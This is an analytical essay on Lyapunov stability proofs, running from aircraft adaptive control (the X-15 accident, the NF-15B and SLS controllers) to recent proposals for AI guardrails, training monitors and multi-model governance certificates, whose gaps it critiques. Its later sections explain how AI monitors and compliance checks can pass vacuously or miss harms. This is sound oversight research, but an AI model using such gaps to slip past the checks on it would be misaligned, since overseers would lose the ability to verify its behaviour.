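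The IEEE Control Systems Society's *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications* (2021) still listed the separation of adaptation from robustness as a main feature of the method, with only the hardware limiting how fast the controller adapts. It argued that a damaged aircraft needs the right control action within two to four seconds, and that slow adaptation cannot provide it.

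The two sides' claims are partly compatible. A fixed PI controller can have a positive delay margin, so it is plausible that the L1 controller keeps one as its adaptation gets faster. But a margin above zero does not show that the L1 controller tolerates more delay than a standard controller that adapts at a moderate speed. The equivalence also makes it unclear what the adaptation contributes, since good performance in a test could come from the PI part alone. A fair experiment would include the equivalent PI controller as a baseline.

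### Models that hold under only one controller

Rohrs's plant also shows that a system that alternates between fitting a model and redesigning its controller can run into trouble, because a model that is useful with one controller may fail with another. The designer's first-order model is accurate for slow inputs and remains useful with a feedback gain of −0.65. Anderson has used a controller gain of 100 to illustrate how such a model can fail. With u = −100y, the designer's model predicts that errors decay at a rate of 201 per second, but in the real plant oscillations double in amplitude about every 0.09 seconds.

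The two cases use the same model and the same plant. High gain makes the loop react at frequencies where the model and the plant differ, so a model's accuracy depends on the controller that uses it. Data collected under the old controller may contain almost no information about these frequencies.

Conversely, plants that behave very differently without control can behave almost identically under feedback. Without control, x' = x + u is unstable and x' = −x + u is stable. With u = −100x, their errors decay at rates of 99 and 101, so a model of either would serve for both.

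An adaptive controller keeps changing its own gains, so it can move out of the range in which its model is valid. Engineers can reduce this risk by changing the controller in small steps and checking the model against new data after each one. This slows adaptation and offers less protection when the plant changes suddenly.

### Proofs that assume the state stays in range

Neural adaptive controllers face a related problem. They use a network with adjustable weights to represent an unknown part of the plant's dynamics. Approximation theorems guarantee that a large enough network can do this to any desired accuracy, but only on a bounded region. A stability proof that relies on this accuracy must therefore show that the state stays in the region. Good approximation there makes V fall when the errors are large, which keeps the state bounded, but the argument is circular unless the bound on the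 state lies inside the region.

In the worked case of the scalar controller, suppose the plant model x' = x + u is a good approximation only while |x| is at most 1.2. The controller starts inside this range, at x = 1, and V falls from the beginning. But x still rises to 1.41, because V also includes the parameter error, and its decrease guarantees only that |x| stays at or below 2.24. Once x passes 1.2, the proof no longer applies, and the true dynamics could push the state further out.

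To guarantee that the state stays within the region, a designer can find a sublevel set of V that contains the starting state and lies entirely inside the region. In this example, the bound on |x| is √(1 + 4/g), where g is the adaptation gain, so any g above 9.1 keeps it below 1.2. The calculation needs an upper limit on the initial parameter error, which is 2 here. It also favours a high gain, and the resulting fast adaptation reduces the delay margin. Alternatively, a separate controller can take over near the edge of the region and push the state back, but it needs a reliable model of the plant there.

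Kokotovic and colleagues make a similar assumption in their stability criterion. They treat the signals that drive adaptation as bounded and independent of the plant's state, although in a real control loop these signals include the state. They call the assumption crucial and limit their result to the neighbourhood of a solution for which it holds. Cirrincione and Fagiolini likewise assume that the state stays in a bounded region, so the theorem for their learned shield needs a separate argument showing that the robot arm's state stays there.

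## Adaptive flight control: proofs, tests and an accident

Engineers flew adaptive controllers before they had Lyapunov proofs for them. Aircraft were an obvious use, because the same movement of a control surface has a large effect in dense air at high speed and almost none near the edge of space. The X-15 rocket planes, which NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, flew through both conditions within minutes. One of the three carried an adaptive controller, Minneapolis Honeywell's MH-96, which had no Lyapunov proof. That aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

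### How the MH-96 set its gain

The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. A simple reference model turned the command into the desired motion, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The MH-96 multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rotation by a variable gain, and moved the control surfaces accordingly. With a high gain, the aircraft follows the model closely, whatever its aerodynamics. But the surfaces and electronics take time to respond, so the loop becomes unstable above some critical gain.

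The critical gain changes throughout a flight. If the control surfaces become ten times as effective during a descent, the critical gain falls to about a tenth of its earlier value. The MH-96 could find it without measurements of speed or altitude. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the gain rose automatically until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and a gain changer then kept the oscillation below a preset size.

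A *limit cycle* is an oscillation that sustains itself at a fixed size. Engineers can predict limit cycles with *describing functions*, which treat a nonlinear component as a gain that depends on the size of the oscillation. Suppose a loop is unstable above a gain of 6 and contains an amplifier that passes small signals unchanged but cannot put out more than 1. If the gain is 12, a small oscillation grows. Once the oscillation exceeds 1, the amplifier clips its peaks, which lowers the effective gain. The effective gain falls to 6 when the oscillation reaches a size of about 2.5, and the oscillation stays at that size.

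Hydraulic actuators are more limited than this amplifier. The X-15's control surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, so they could follow an oscillation of one cycle per second only up to 4.1 degrees in either direction. At larger amplitudes they lag behind the command, and extra lag can destabilize a control loop, as it did in Rohrs's counterexample.

The MH-96 nevertheless served well for years. NASA reports that the aircraft responded almost identically in nearly all aerodynamic conditions, that designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data, and that pilots generally didn't notice when an electronic component failed. The drawbacks it lists are that pilot commands and stray signals could lower the gain at bad moments, and that the gain sometimes rose above its critical value, where saturation and mechanical play led to growing aircraft motions.

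### Flight 3-65

The fatal flight was the aircraft's 65th. The times below are counted from its release by the carrier aircraft and are derived from the chronology in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Minutes:seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
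| 1:27 | He switches his main attitude display to a second mode |
| 1:33–1:53 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre exceeds its limits, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
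| 4:30 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The motor drove a probe in a wing-tip pod. It had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, but it contained a high-voltage part that arced in thin air. Management hadn't required environmental tests for equipment it didn't consider flight-critical. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted and very probably couldn't recognize the control problems.

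The display made matters worse because its second mode, for precise pointing during experiments, changed what the same instrument showed. Adams's later control movements are consistent with his reading it as if it were in the normal mode, and he didn't correct the drift to the right. NASA names the lack of a mode indication on this instrument as a primary contributing factor.

Ground controllers saw erratic telemetry from the first minute, and one of them noticed a control problem during the wing-rocking manoeuvre. They didn't tell the pilot, Adams, about the anomalies because they assumed that he knew more than they did. Thirty-six seconds before Adams reported the spin, they told him that he was a little high but in "real good shape". Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear.

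The MH-96 was known to enter limit cycles near its maximum gain, and engineers had considered these oscillations harmless. In the final dive, it drove the control surfaces back and forth through their full range at maximum rate, and the resulting loads destroyed the aircraft. Adams had forgotten to switch the controller off when he took manual control of the rockets. Barshi and colleagues think switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

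A proof for the control loop might have exposed the limit cycle if its model included the actuator limits. It could not have covered the motor or the display. Describing functions were available in the 1960s, and NASA's later review used them to explain the oscillation. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, told NASA that engineers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case.

### A Lyapunov-based redesign

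Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), first with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and then with a controller of their own. Their aircraft model was nonlinear and included the limits on how far the control surfaces could move.

The new controller starts from fixed-gain designs for ten points along the planned trajectory. An adaptive part adds corrections, using an update rule from a Lyapunov argument like the one for the scalar controller. If the adaptive gains grow beyond a set bound, a leak pulls them back. The controller also calculates how much of the tracking error comes from a control surface reaching its limit, and adapts only to the rest. Without this step, the gains would keep growing in response to an error that a stronger command cannot reduce.

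In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) re-examined the accident using a Lyapunov-based adaptive controller. They simulated the flight with this controller and with the MH-96, the aircraft's original one. To represent the electrical disturbance, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand pitch and roll surface by 80 per cent after 80 seconds. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft slowly drifted off its heading, left its trajectory near the peak and entered a spin, while the gain went into a limit cycle. With the new controller, it completed the manoeuvre about as well as without the failure, although the surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits.

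The 2008 paper claims that with a modern controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe. The simulation doesn't support this. It shows only that, in this model, the new controller can handle a weakened surface that the reconstructed MH-96 cannot. Nor does it establish that a weakened surface caused the accident. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript, without flight recordings, and they present the failure as one that could have led to the crash. Their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

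NASA's later findings make the simulation a weaker match for the accident. In the simulation, an automatic controller with correct altitude and speed readings took the pilot's place, so no one could misread a display. The new controller also needs the angle of attack and the sideslip angle, which give the direction of the airflow relative to the aircraft. NASA notes that the readings of both were unreliable at high altitude, and on the fatal flight Adams switched their source to a system whose malfunction lights were on. A more relevant test would give the controller corrupted measurements.

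The comparison also changes several things at once. Dydek and colleagues credit the result to adaptation, additional measurements, the treatment of saturation and a good fixed-gain controller. A run with only the fixed-gain part would show how much the adaptation contributed. The stability proof uses equations linearized around the planned trajectory, so it establishes little about an aircraft that is already spinning.

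### A proof for a network that learns in flight

After work in simulation, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme put neural networks into the control loop of the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards (small surfaces ahead of the wing). The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft flyable.

In 2003, NASA-funded researchers published a Lyapunov proof for a network in an adaptive flight controller of this kind. The network, a *dynamic cell structure*, spreads a set of reference points over the data it receives. They proved that the network settles from any starting setting as long as it learns from fixed data.

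In flight the data keep changing, so the settings the network is approaching also change and V can rise, as it did for the content filter with a moving target. The researchers therefore called for a monitor to detect unstable deviations in real time. Tests with data from an F-15 simulator supported the approach, though the researchers described this evidence as heuristic.

The 2003 proof does not apply to the programme's second generation, which used a different kind of network. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues describe this "sigma-pi" network, which multiplies signals such as pitch rate by adjustable weights and adds the results to the command of a fixed controller. Each weight changes in proportion to the error times the signal it multiplies, as the gain of the scalar adaptive controller did. The designers added three of the repairs for drift described earlier: a leak that grows with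 the error, limits on the weights, and dead zones set to 120 per cent of the errors in simulated manoeuvres without a failure.

### What happened in flight

Before the flights, Burken and colleagues simulated two failures. In the first, the canards responded to changes in angle of attack at half their normal strength and in the wrong direction, which made the aircraft less stable. Without the network, the aircraft overshot two or three times after each pilot command. With the network, its response was better damped and, by the third command, almost matched the reference model. In the second failure, a stabilator, one of the tail surfaces that control pitch and roll, jammed 4 degrees from its normal position. Rolling then disturbed the vertical acceleration about 40 per cent less with the network than without it.

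The test team used software to produce the canard failure in flight and increased its strength in steps. A multiplier of 1 is normal. Bosworth reports the stability margins in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. The gain margin, converted here from decibels to a percentage, is the fall in loop gain that would make the aircraft unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag that would do the same.

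| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall in gain, no adaptation | With adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1 | 30% | 53% | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12.4° | not flown |

Adaptation made little difference to the margins for the mildest failure, the one in the simulations, but a large difference for the severe ones. These measurements come from a real aircraft, including its actuators and structure, so they are stronger evidence of a benefit than the simulated X-15 rescue.

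The weights did not clearly converge, however. They changed during each manoeuvre whenever the error left the dead zone, and for the larger failures some showed no sign of settling. The largest changes came from frequency sweeps, in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster and faster. No aircraft could follow the command at the highest frequencies, but the network still adjusted its weights in response to the resulting error. After a second sweep at a multiplier of −1.5, one weight had reached its limit.

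By then the aircraft matched the reference model better, but adaptation had raised the loop gain enough to shrink the stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that continued adaptation could eventually excite vibrations in the structure. The update rule contains the tracking error but no measure of the stability margin, so adaptation can improve tracking while making the aircraft less safe. He suggests including the margin in the adaptation, or relaxing the reference model so that the aircraft can follow it with a lower gain. The goal had been a response so close to the reference model that pilots would not notice the difference, but the aircraft never achieved this, even with adaptation.

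The flight results with a jammed stabilator also differed from the predictions. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response in flight, but that pilots flying in formation tended to set off oscillations in roll. The earlier simulation used prerecorded stick movements, which don't react to what the aircraft does, so it left out the feedback loop between the pilot and the adapting controller.

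### The Space Launch System

NASA's Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, has an adaptive controller with much less freedom. Its autopilot uses gains that change on a preset schedule during the ascent. The *adaptive augmenting control* only multiplies the autopilot's main command by a number k, which is normally 1 and is limited to between 0.5 and 2.

Rockets have crashed because of errors that such a controller might have corrected. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) cites a Conestoga rocket that crashed in 1995. Its designers had the wrong frequency for one of its bending vibrations, so the control system reacted to the bending until the steering ran out of hydraulic fluid.

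Leaving out the limits and simplifying a filter, they write the rule for k in a form equivalent to

k'/c = E − S − (k − 1).

E grows when the rocket deviates from its reference model, and S grows when the steering commands oscillate rapidly. The last term is a leak that pulls k back to 1, and c sets the speed. If E stays at 0.6 and S at zero, k settles at 1.6. If both are zero, (k − 1)² falls exponentially. The S term derives from the adaptive controllers of the X-15 era. The MH-96 raised its gain until the loop oscillated, whereas this controller returns k to 1 when E and S are zero.

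The limits match a standard margin in rocket design. The fixed autopilot should remain stable if its gain halves or doubles, so a rocket that behaves as modelled should remain stable at any constant k within the limits. The limits also restrict how much the system can help in a severe failure. If a fault cuts the effect of steering to a quarter of normal, doubling the command restores it only to half.

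A varying k needs a separate analysis, because a system can be stable at every constant gain and unstable when the gain changes. For example, x'' = −k·x − 0.2·x' is stable for every positive constant k. But if k is 2 whenever x moves towards zero and 0.5 whenever it moves away, each swing is 45 per cent larger than the one before. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes how NASA calculated the largest time-varying gain changes that the rocket could tolerate. The calculation allows for the worst possible pattern of changes, whether or not the update rule would produce it.

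The Lyapunov proof covers only the E term and the leak, not the limits on k and the steering or the S term, which is intended to prevent structural oscillation. It also requires two changes to the design that NASA assessed. The multiplier must act on the same signal that drives its update, and the update must use the square of that signal. The reason is the same as for the scalar controller, whose update rule had to cancel the product of the tracking error and the signal that the gain multiplies. When those two signals are the same, the product is a square. With the leak, the proof guarantees only ultimate boundedness.

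NASA therefore also used other methods. Random simulations within the expected range of conditions showed no harm, but they were a weak test because the fixed autopilot handled those conditions by itself and k barely changed. The engineers added simulations with larger errors and a set of extreme failures designed to exercise the controller, and acknowledged that there could be failures they had not thought of. They used an extended form of describing function analysis to study the S term and the stability of the whole system.

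*Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* reports that the adaptive part was the only component of the rocket's autopilot that had never flown. In 2013, before the rocket was ready, NASA programmed an F/A-18 fighter to respond as sluggishly as the rocket and flew more than 100 simulated ascents. In *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*, VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues describe using the controller against a real structural oscillation in that aircraft.

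The rocket first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the adaptive controller performed as intended and that its response reflected a trajectory within expectations. The flight is good evidence that the controller does no harm on a normal ascent, but little evidence that it would save a failing rocket, because it is designed to do almost nothing when the ascent is normal.

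### Certification

The designers of the rocket's controller planned for certification from the start. They judged that a "black box" with many adaptive gains would be hard to justify for a crewed vehicle, even if it performed better, because engineers could not relate it to the usual stability margins. They also kept the option of switching off the adaptive part.

Civil regulators make a similar distinction for machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed once trained, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation, and treats them as different problems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and defers learning in operation. The agency followed this guidance in November 2025 with its first formal proposal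 for rules on AI in aviation.

An inspector can check the margins of a frozen controller. Its weights are the same on every flight, so a margin measured in a test still applies in service at the same flight condition. On the NF-15B, the weights were still changing during the measurement, so Bosworth could calculate the margins with adaptation only after fixing the weights at their average values, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary.

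## Lyapunov claims for AI guardrails, alignment and governance

An aircraft obeys laws of motion that engineers can test separately from any controller. Nobody has comparable equations for how a language model's behaviour changes when people retrain it, connect it to other models or add *guardrails* (mechanisms that check or correct what it does). Anyone who wants a Lyapunov proof for such a system has to choose the state, write down the dynamics and pick the target. Several recent proposals do this. They differ mainly in whether they derive the decrease of V from an explicit model or assume it.

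### The squared distance to a chosen target

SIGMA, which its developer presented on an online forum in 2026, looks for contradictions in an AI system's stored knowledge. It represents this knowledge as a graph of vertices joined by edges, and adds vertices where the stored items cannot all be consistent. In the first stability theorem, the developer defines r as the number of edges per vertex and uses V = (r − 3)² to conclude that r converges to 3.

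For a single quantity, this V proves little beyond what is assumed. Its rate of change is 2(r − 3)·r', which is negative exactly when r is moving towards 3, so "V falls" and "r moves towards 3" are the same claim. The theorem needs some other basis for that claim. Its assumptions include "monotone feedback", which in effect means that r tends to rise when it is below the target and to fall when it is above.

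The number of edges each new vertex brings determines where r converges. Suppose a graph starts with 150 vertices and 300 edges, and every new vertex brings 3 edges. By the time it has 515 vertices, the size SIGMA reached in its test run, r has risen from 2 to 2.71 and V has fallen from 1 to 0.08. If every new vertex brought 5 edges instead, r would reach 4.13 and continue towards 5, and V = (r − 5)² would "prove" convergence just as well. One has to find the number of edges per new vertex from the program or from experiments, and the squared distance adds little once that number is known.

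The target also has no evident connection with safety, since a store of false statements can have three edges per vertex too.

A second theorem uses the same kind of V for a measure of how well connected the graph is, with a target of 0.530. The developer states that the assumptions of both theorems held in one run of 500 cycles but have not yet been derived from first principles. One run is also weak evidence for the targets, because any series that settles ends up near some number, and its squared distance from that number then approaches zero. A better test would fix both targets in advance and start new runs from graphs with very different densities.

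The developer also reports that an indicator built from the same quantities gave a warning 1 to 70 cycles before every major spike in contradictions. The indicator could be useful even if the theorems fail, but its value depends on how often it gives false alarms.

### A V that nobody has constructed

*Calibrated Transparency*, a more ambitious forum proposal, targets models with roughly 10 billion to a trillion parameters. One of its five axioms is that a Lyapunov function V exists. V must be zero only at equilibria inside a safe set, and must fall with every system update that satisfies certain constraints. The proposal gives no formula for V. It suggests searching for one among polynomials, but even a quadratic V for 10 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ coefficients. The proposal includes a request for feedback on whether the approach is feasible for models with billions of parameters.

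The procedure for updating the model stops if V exceeds a fixed maximum, and otherwise accepts any update that raises V by no more than a small tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.001, 1,000 accepted updates can raise V by 1. The procedure can keep V under a ceiling, which may be enough if every state under the ceiling is safe, but it doesn't make V fall.

One of the proposal's metrics, the "stability index" e^(−|V'|), penalizes a fall in V as much as an equally fast rise. A system needs at least 0.90 to pass. A system stuck in a bad state has V' = 0 and scores a perfect 1. One that is recovering, with V falling at a rate of 0.5, scores 0.61 and fails, while one that is slowly deteriorating, with V rising at a rate of 0.1, scores 0.905 and passes. Counting only increases in V would repair the index.

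The proposal's main theorem contains a more serious error. It limits the probability that at least one of several failures occurs, and the axiom about V enters as one term that shrinks exponentially over time. For two failures with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, the limit is

ε₁ + ε₂ − max(0, ε₁ + ε₂ − 1 + ρ),

where ρ is an upper limit on how strongly the failures depend on each other. When ρ is 1, the formula gives zero for any ε₁ and ε₂. Two failures that always happen together, in one case out of ten, would then count as impossible. It is legitimate to subtract the probability that both failures occur, but this requires a guaranteed minimum for the overlap, and ρ is a maximum.

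The proposal schedules the construction of the Lyapunov function V and a 90-day case study on a frontier model for a later phase, so it has not yet shown that its central axiom holds.

### A regulator for the learning rate

*Parent-Guided Adaptive Reliability (PGAR)* (Rankawat, 2026) gives an explicit Lyapunov function V. A supervising program monitors a neural network during training and calculates a reliability score R between 0 and 1. The score reflects sudden changes in the loss, overconfident predictions and how well the network has recovered from earlier disturbances. The learning rate is η₀·R^δ, with δ between 0 and 1, so training slows when reliability drops. V is the loss plus κ(1 − R), where κ is a positive constant.

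The proof sketch assumes that every update points sufficiently downhill on the loss, which excludes much of what goes wrong in practice. Rankawat names Adam as a possible base for the method, but in the earlier example of Adam's failure, two of the three steps in each cycle go uphill on the total loss.

The sketch also relies on an assumption that appears midway through but not in its numbered list. Unreliability, 1 − R, must shrink by a fixed share at each step, apart from a bounded disturbance. But the supervisor's job is to lower R when something goes wrong, which raises V. If R drops from 1 to 0.5, V rises by κ/2 even when the loss stays the same. Even if this drop counts as a disturbance, nothing in the sketch offsets it when R starts at 1.

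V can rise even when every assumption holds. Suppose the loss is w²/2 and each update has size 1 and points downhill, as Adam's updates do when its running averages have no memory. With a learning rate of 0.1 and R constant at 1, all the conditions hold for w between −1 and 1. Starting from w = 0.03, the next step leads to −0.07, and V rises from 0.00045 to 0.00245. The weight then alternates between 0.03 and −0.07 forever. The sketch weighs the increase in loss from overshooting against the decrease from moving downhill, but that decrease approaches zero near a minimum because the slope does. The weaker claim that the loss falls while the slope is steep would still hold.

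Rankawat tested PGAR on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two standard sets of small images, with three runs each. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.0 per cent, compared with 98.4 for Adam. The calibration error, which measures how far a network's confidence differs from its accuracy, was 1.74 per cent, compared with 3.21 for Adam. The network recovered from a disturbance in 126 steps, compared with 210 for Adam. Adam's recovery time was therefore 67 per cent longer than PGAR's, but a separate comparison in the same paper gives 92 per cent.

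The results suggest that lowering the learning rate during instability helps on easy tasks. They don't test the theorem, because the reported measures do not include V. A comparison with Adam on a well-chosen decaying learning-rate schedule would show whether the supervisor adds anything beyond this standard remedy.

### Models that adapt to each other

Even a correct proof for each of several systems doesn't carry over to the group. Let x and y be the errors of two adaptive systems that influence each other:

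x' = −x + ky and y' = −y + kx.

If y stays at zero, x decays at rate 1, as V = x² proves, and the same holds for y if x stays at zero. Adding and subtracting the two equations shows how the pair behaves together. The sum x + y changes at the rate (k − 1)(x + y), and the difference x − y decays at rate 1 + k. When k exceeds 1, the sum grows. At k = 1.2, it doubles about every 3.5 time units, although each system would converge to zero on its own.

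The obvious joint candidate, V = x² + y², changes at the rate −2x² − 2y² + 4kxy. At x = y = 1, this rate is 4(k − 1), which is positive when k > 1. The 4kxy term comes from the coupling, so no test of either system alone can reveal it.

*Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (Nagaraj, 2026) extends this analysis to groups of generative models that keep adapting while in use. It addresses *model risk management*, in which institutions validate and monitor their models, usually one at a time. Models can become coupled when they share training data, components or a reward signal.

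For two models, Nagaraj's equations have a minus sign in front of the coupling, so x' = −x − ky and y' = −y − kx when the shared target is zero. The limit is again k = 1, but above it the difference now grows and the sum decays. If one model is above the target, the other moves below it, which pushes the first even higher.

For larger groups, the limit is the models' decay rate divided by the size of the most negative eigenvalue of the coupling matrix, the table of how strongly each model affects each other one. With five models and a decay rate of 0.1, the network's shape makes a fourfold difference:

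| Network | Exact limit on coupling | Limit found in simulation | Limit that V can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model linked to every other | 0.400 | 0.404 | 0.400 |
| Ring | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| Star, with one hub | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.080 |

V is half the sum of all squared errors. It gives a lower limit for the star because the star's matrix is not normal, which is also the property that let the pressure vessel overshoot. The proof is conservative here, since it fails to certify some stable networks but never certifies an unstable one.

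Unlike the proposals discussed so far, this one correctly derives the decrease of V from stated equations, but the equations do not match the coupling it describes. Nagaraj says the coupling pulls each model towards an average of the shared target and the other models, but the formula pushes each model away from the others. If two models moved towards each other, with x' = −x + k(y − x) and the same equation for y with x and y swapped, their sum would decay at rate 1 and their difference at rate 1 + 2k, so the pair would be stable at every k. One would have to measure how real models affect each other before using any of the limits in the table.

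The choice of state raises a similar difficulty. If the state were a model's raw weights, the target would be all weights at zero, which Nagaraj calls "not a desirable state but a destroyed one". The paper therefore uses a smaller state, such as a few adjustable parameters measured from a validated reference point. It assumes that this state follows linear equations with the same decay rate in every model. Nagaraj stresses that the simulations, which use the same equations, are not evidence about models in production.

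### What a company should have to prove

The paper also shows how a governance requirement based on V can be empty. A regulator might ask a company to prove every day that V is falling fast enough at the models' current state. But the company calculates V' from its declared equations, so it always passes if those equations are stable. Suppose the declared equation is x' = −x, V is x²/2, and the rule requires V' to be at most −V. Then V' is −2V, and the system passes by a margin of 0.5 at x = 1 and 5,000 at x = 100. If something outside the equations drives the system far from its target, the margin grows.

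Nagaraj proves this in general and proposes a different requirement. The company would prove once per configuration that its coupling is below the limit V can certify. It could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the regulator without revealing the coupling matrix. Daily reports could then cover the measured value of V, which can leave its expected range. However, the workflow later in the same paper still has companies submit the empty test every day.

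A zero-knowledge proof establishes that the matrix the company declared is stable. An inspector with access to the company's shared data and training systems would have to check whether it is the right matrix.

Nagaraj suggests that an examiner could also shift the shared target and check whether the models respond as the equations predict. This would test the premise that the real system obeys the update rule. In simulations of the fully linked network, the response became visible after 13 steps at a coupling of 0.2, but took more than 2,000 steps at 0.05. Nagaraj therefore recommends a minimum coupling of 0.2 for the test, although this exceeds the stability limit in the ring and star networks.

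In the study that Nagaraj calls central, ten uncoupled models drift slightly in the same direction, and V rises by about two-thirds in each. No model sets off its own alarm, but the total sets off the group alarm. A model's own alarm requires twice the normal value, while the group alarm requires only 1.5 times. With a factor of 1.5 for both, nine of the ten models would have set off their own alarms. A tighter limit for the group is reasonable because random fluctuations partly cancel in a total. The result is about the precision of monitoring and doesn't reveal a danger that exists only at the level of the group.

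### Steering a text generator

Nagaraj's V measures how far models have moved from a reference point, which may have little to do with the text they generate. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a classifier to score the output's toxicity and a controller that intervenes during generation.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, which it updates through many layers. Singh and colleagues treat the layers as continuous time, so each token's representation follows a smooth path, and all the representations together form the state. The classifier scores the last token, and the controller adjusts the first, which influences the last through the model's attention mechanism.

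Let h be the toxicity threshold minus the score, so that h is positive when the text counts as safe. An ordinary barrier function lets h come arbitrarily close to zero. Singh and colleagues want to keep h above a margin ε, and use the *barrier Lyapunov function*

V = ln(h/(h − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 1.10 at h = 0.15 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. It becomes infinite at the margin, so h can't reach 0.1 if V stays finite.

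V can't fall to zero here because h can't exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the lowest possible V is 0.22. The controller therefore has a target clearance, 0.3 in the tests, and must reduce V towards its value at that clearance whenever h is smaller. According to the theorem, h never drops below the smaller of 0.3 and its starting value.

This decrease is derived, because the controller selects its input at each moment to satisfy the required inequality. The theorem depends on several conditions:

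- The first token can influence the score. The proof covers only the region where this holds, and someone has to check it for each trained model.
- The controller can apply an input of any size, and adjusts it continuously.
- The classifier is smooth. If it isn't, a smooth copy can replace it, and the margin shrinks by the largest difference between the two. A margin of 0.1 and a difference of 0.03 leave 0.07.
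- A prompt that starts below the target clearance must already be improving fast enough.

The model of the transformer also leaves out separate layers, rounding, the rule that stops tokens from attending to later ones, and the random choice of the next token. Singh and colleagues list these limits and conclude that "nothing is claimed for deployed language models".

Their simulation has two tokens, each a point on a circle. The toxicity score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a direction they chose as safe, and "toxic" means more than 60 degrees away from that direction. They compared their filter with an ordinary barrier filter in 150 runs without a disturbance and 40 runs for each size of a worst-case disturbance to the controller's input.

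| Result | Ordinary barrier filter | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the smallest h in each run | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Crossed the threshold, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Crossed the margin, no disturbance | not applicable | 1.3% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance up to 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed the margin, disturbance up to 0.1 | not applicable | 42% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance up to 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
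| Typical control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |

According to the theorem, no undisturbed run should cross the margin, but two did. Singh and colleagues think the likely reason is that the simulated controller updates in steps, and they leave a test with smaller steps for later. The filter kept a much larger distance from the threshold, but used 56 times the effort. The comparison doesn't show that V caused the larger distance, because the ordinary filter had no margin to enforce. A fairer comparison would use the same barrier filter with its threshold moved inwards by 0.1.

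The target is the classifier's threshold, so the proof does not cover harm that the classifier misses. The earlier proof for the content filter has the same limitation.

### A guardrail trained on outcomes

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) also use control theory, but they measure results instead of proving convergence. They define failure by real-world outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget. They object to guardrails that can only refuse, because an AI driver that stops giving commands in front of an obstacle will hit it.

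The guardrail ReGuard estimates a *safety value*, the smallest margin from failure that the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose a car can only brake, is 20 metres from a wall and needs 25 metres to stop. Its current margin is 20 metres, but its safety value is −5 metres, so a collision is already unavoidable. The value doesn't have to fall over time, and the system doesn't need an equilibrium. If a proposed action would make the value negative, ReGuard replaces it with an action of its own.

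Pandya and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model to estimate this value from text descriptions by letting it fail in simulators. In a driving task, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A version with exact information about the simulated world succeeded in 85.2 per cent. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, succeeded in 39.5 per cent, though this is weak evidence about newer models.

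The same guardrail also improved the driving of other language models. A monitor that had learned only whether the *next* step would cause a failure did much worse, even with a good recovery policy, because it intervened too late.

In a shopping task, the guardrail had to keep a basket under $50 by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight baskets, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. When ReGuard only advised a simulated human driver, the success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent.

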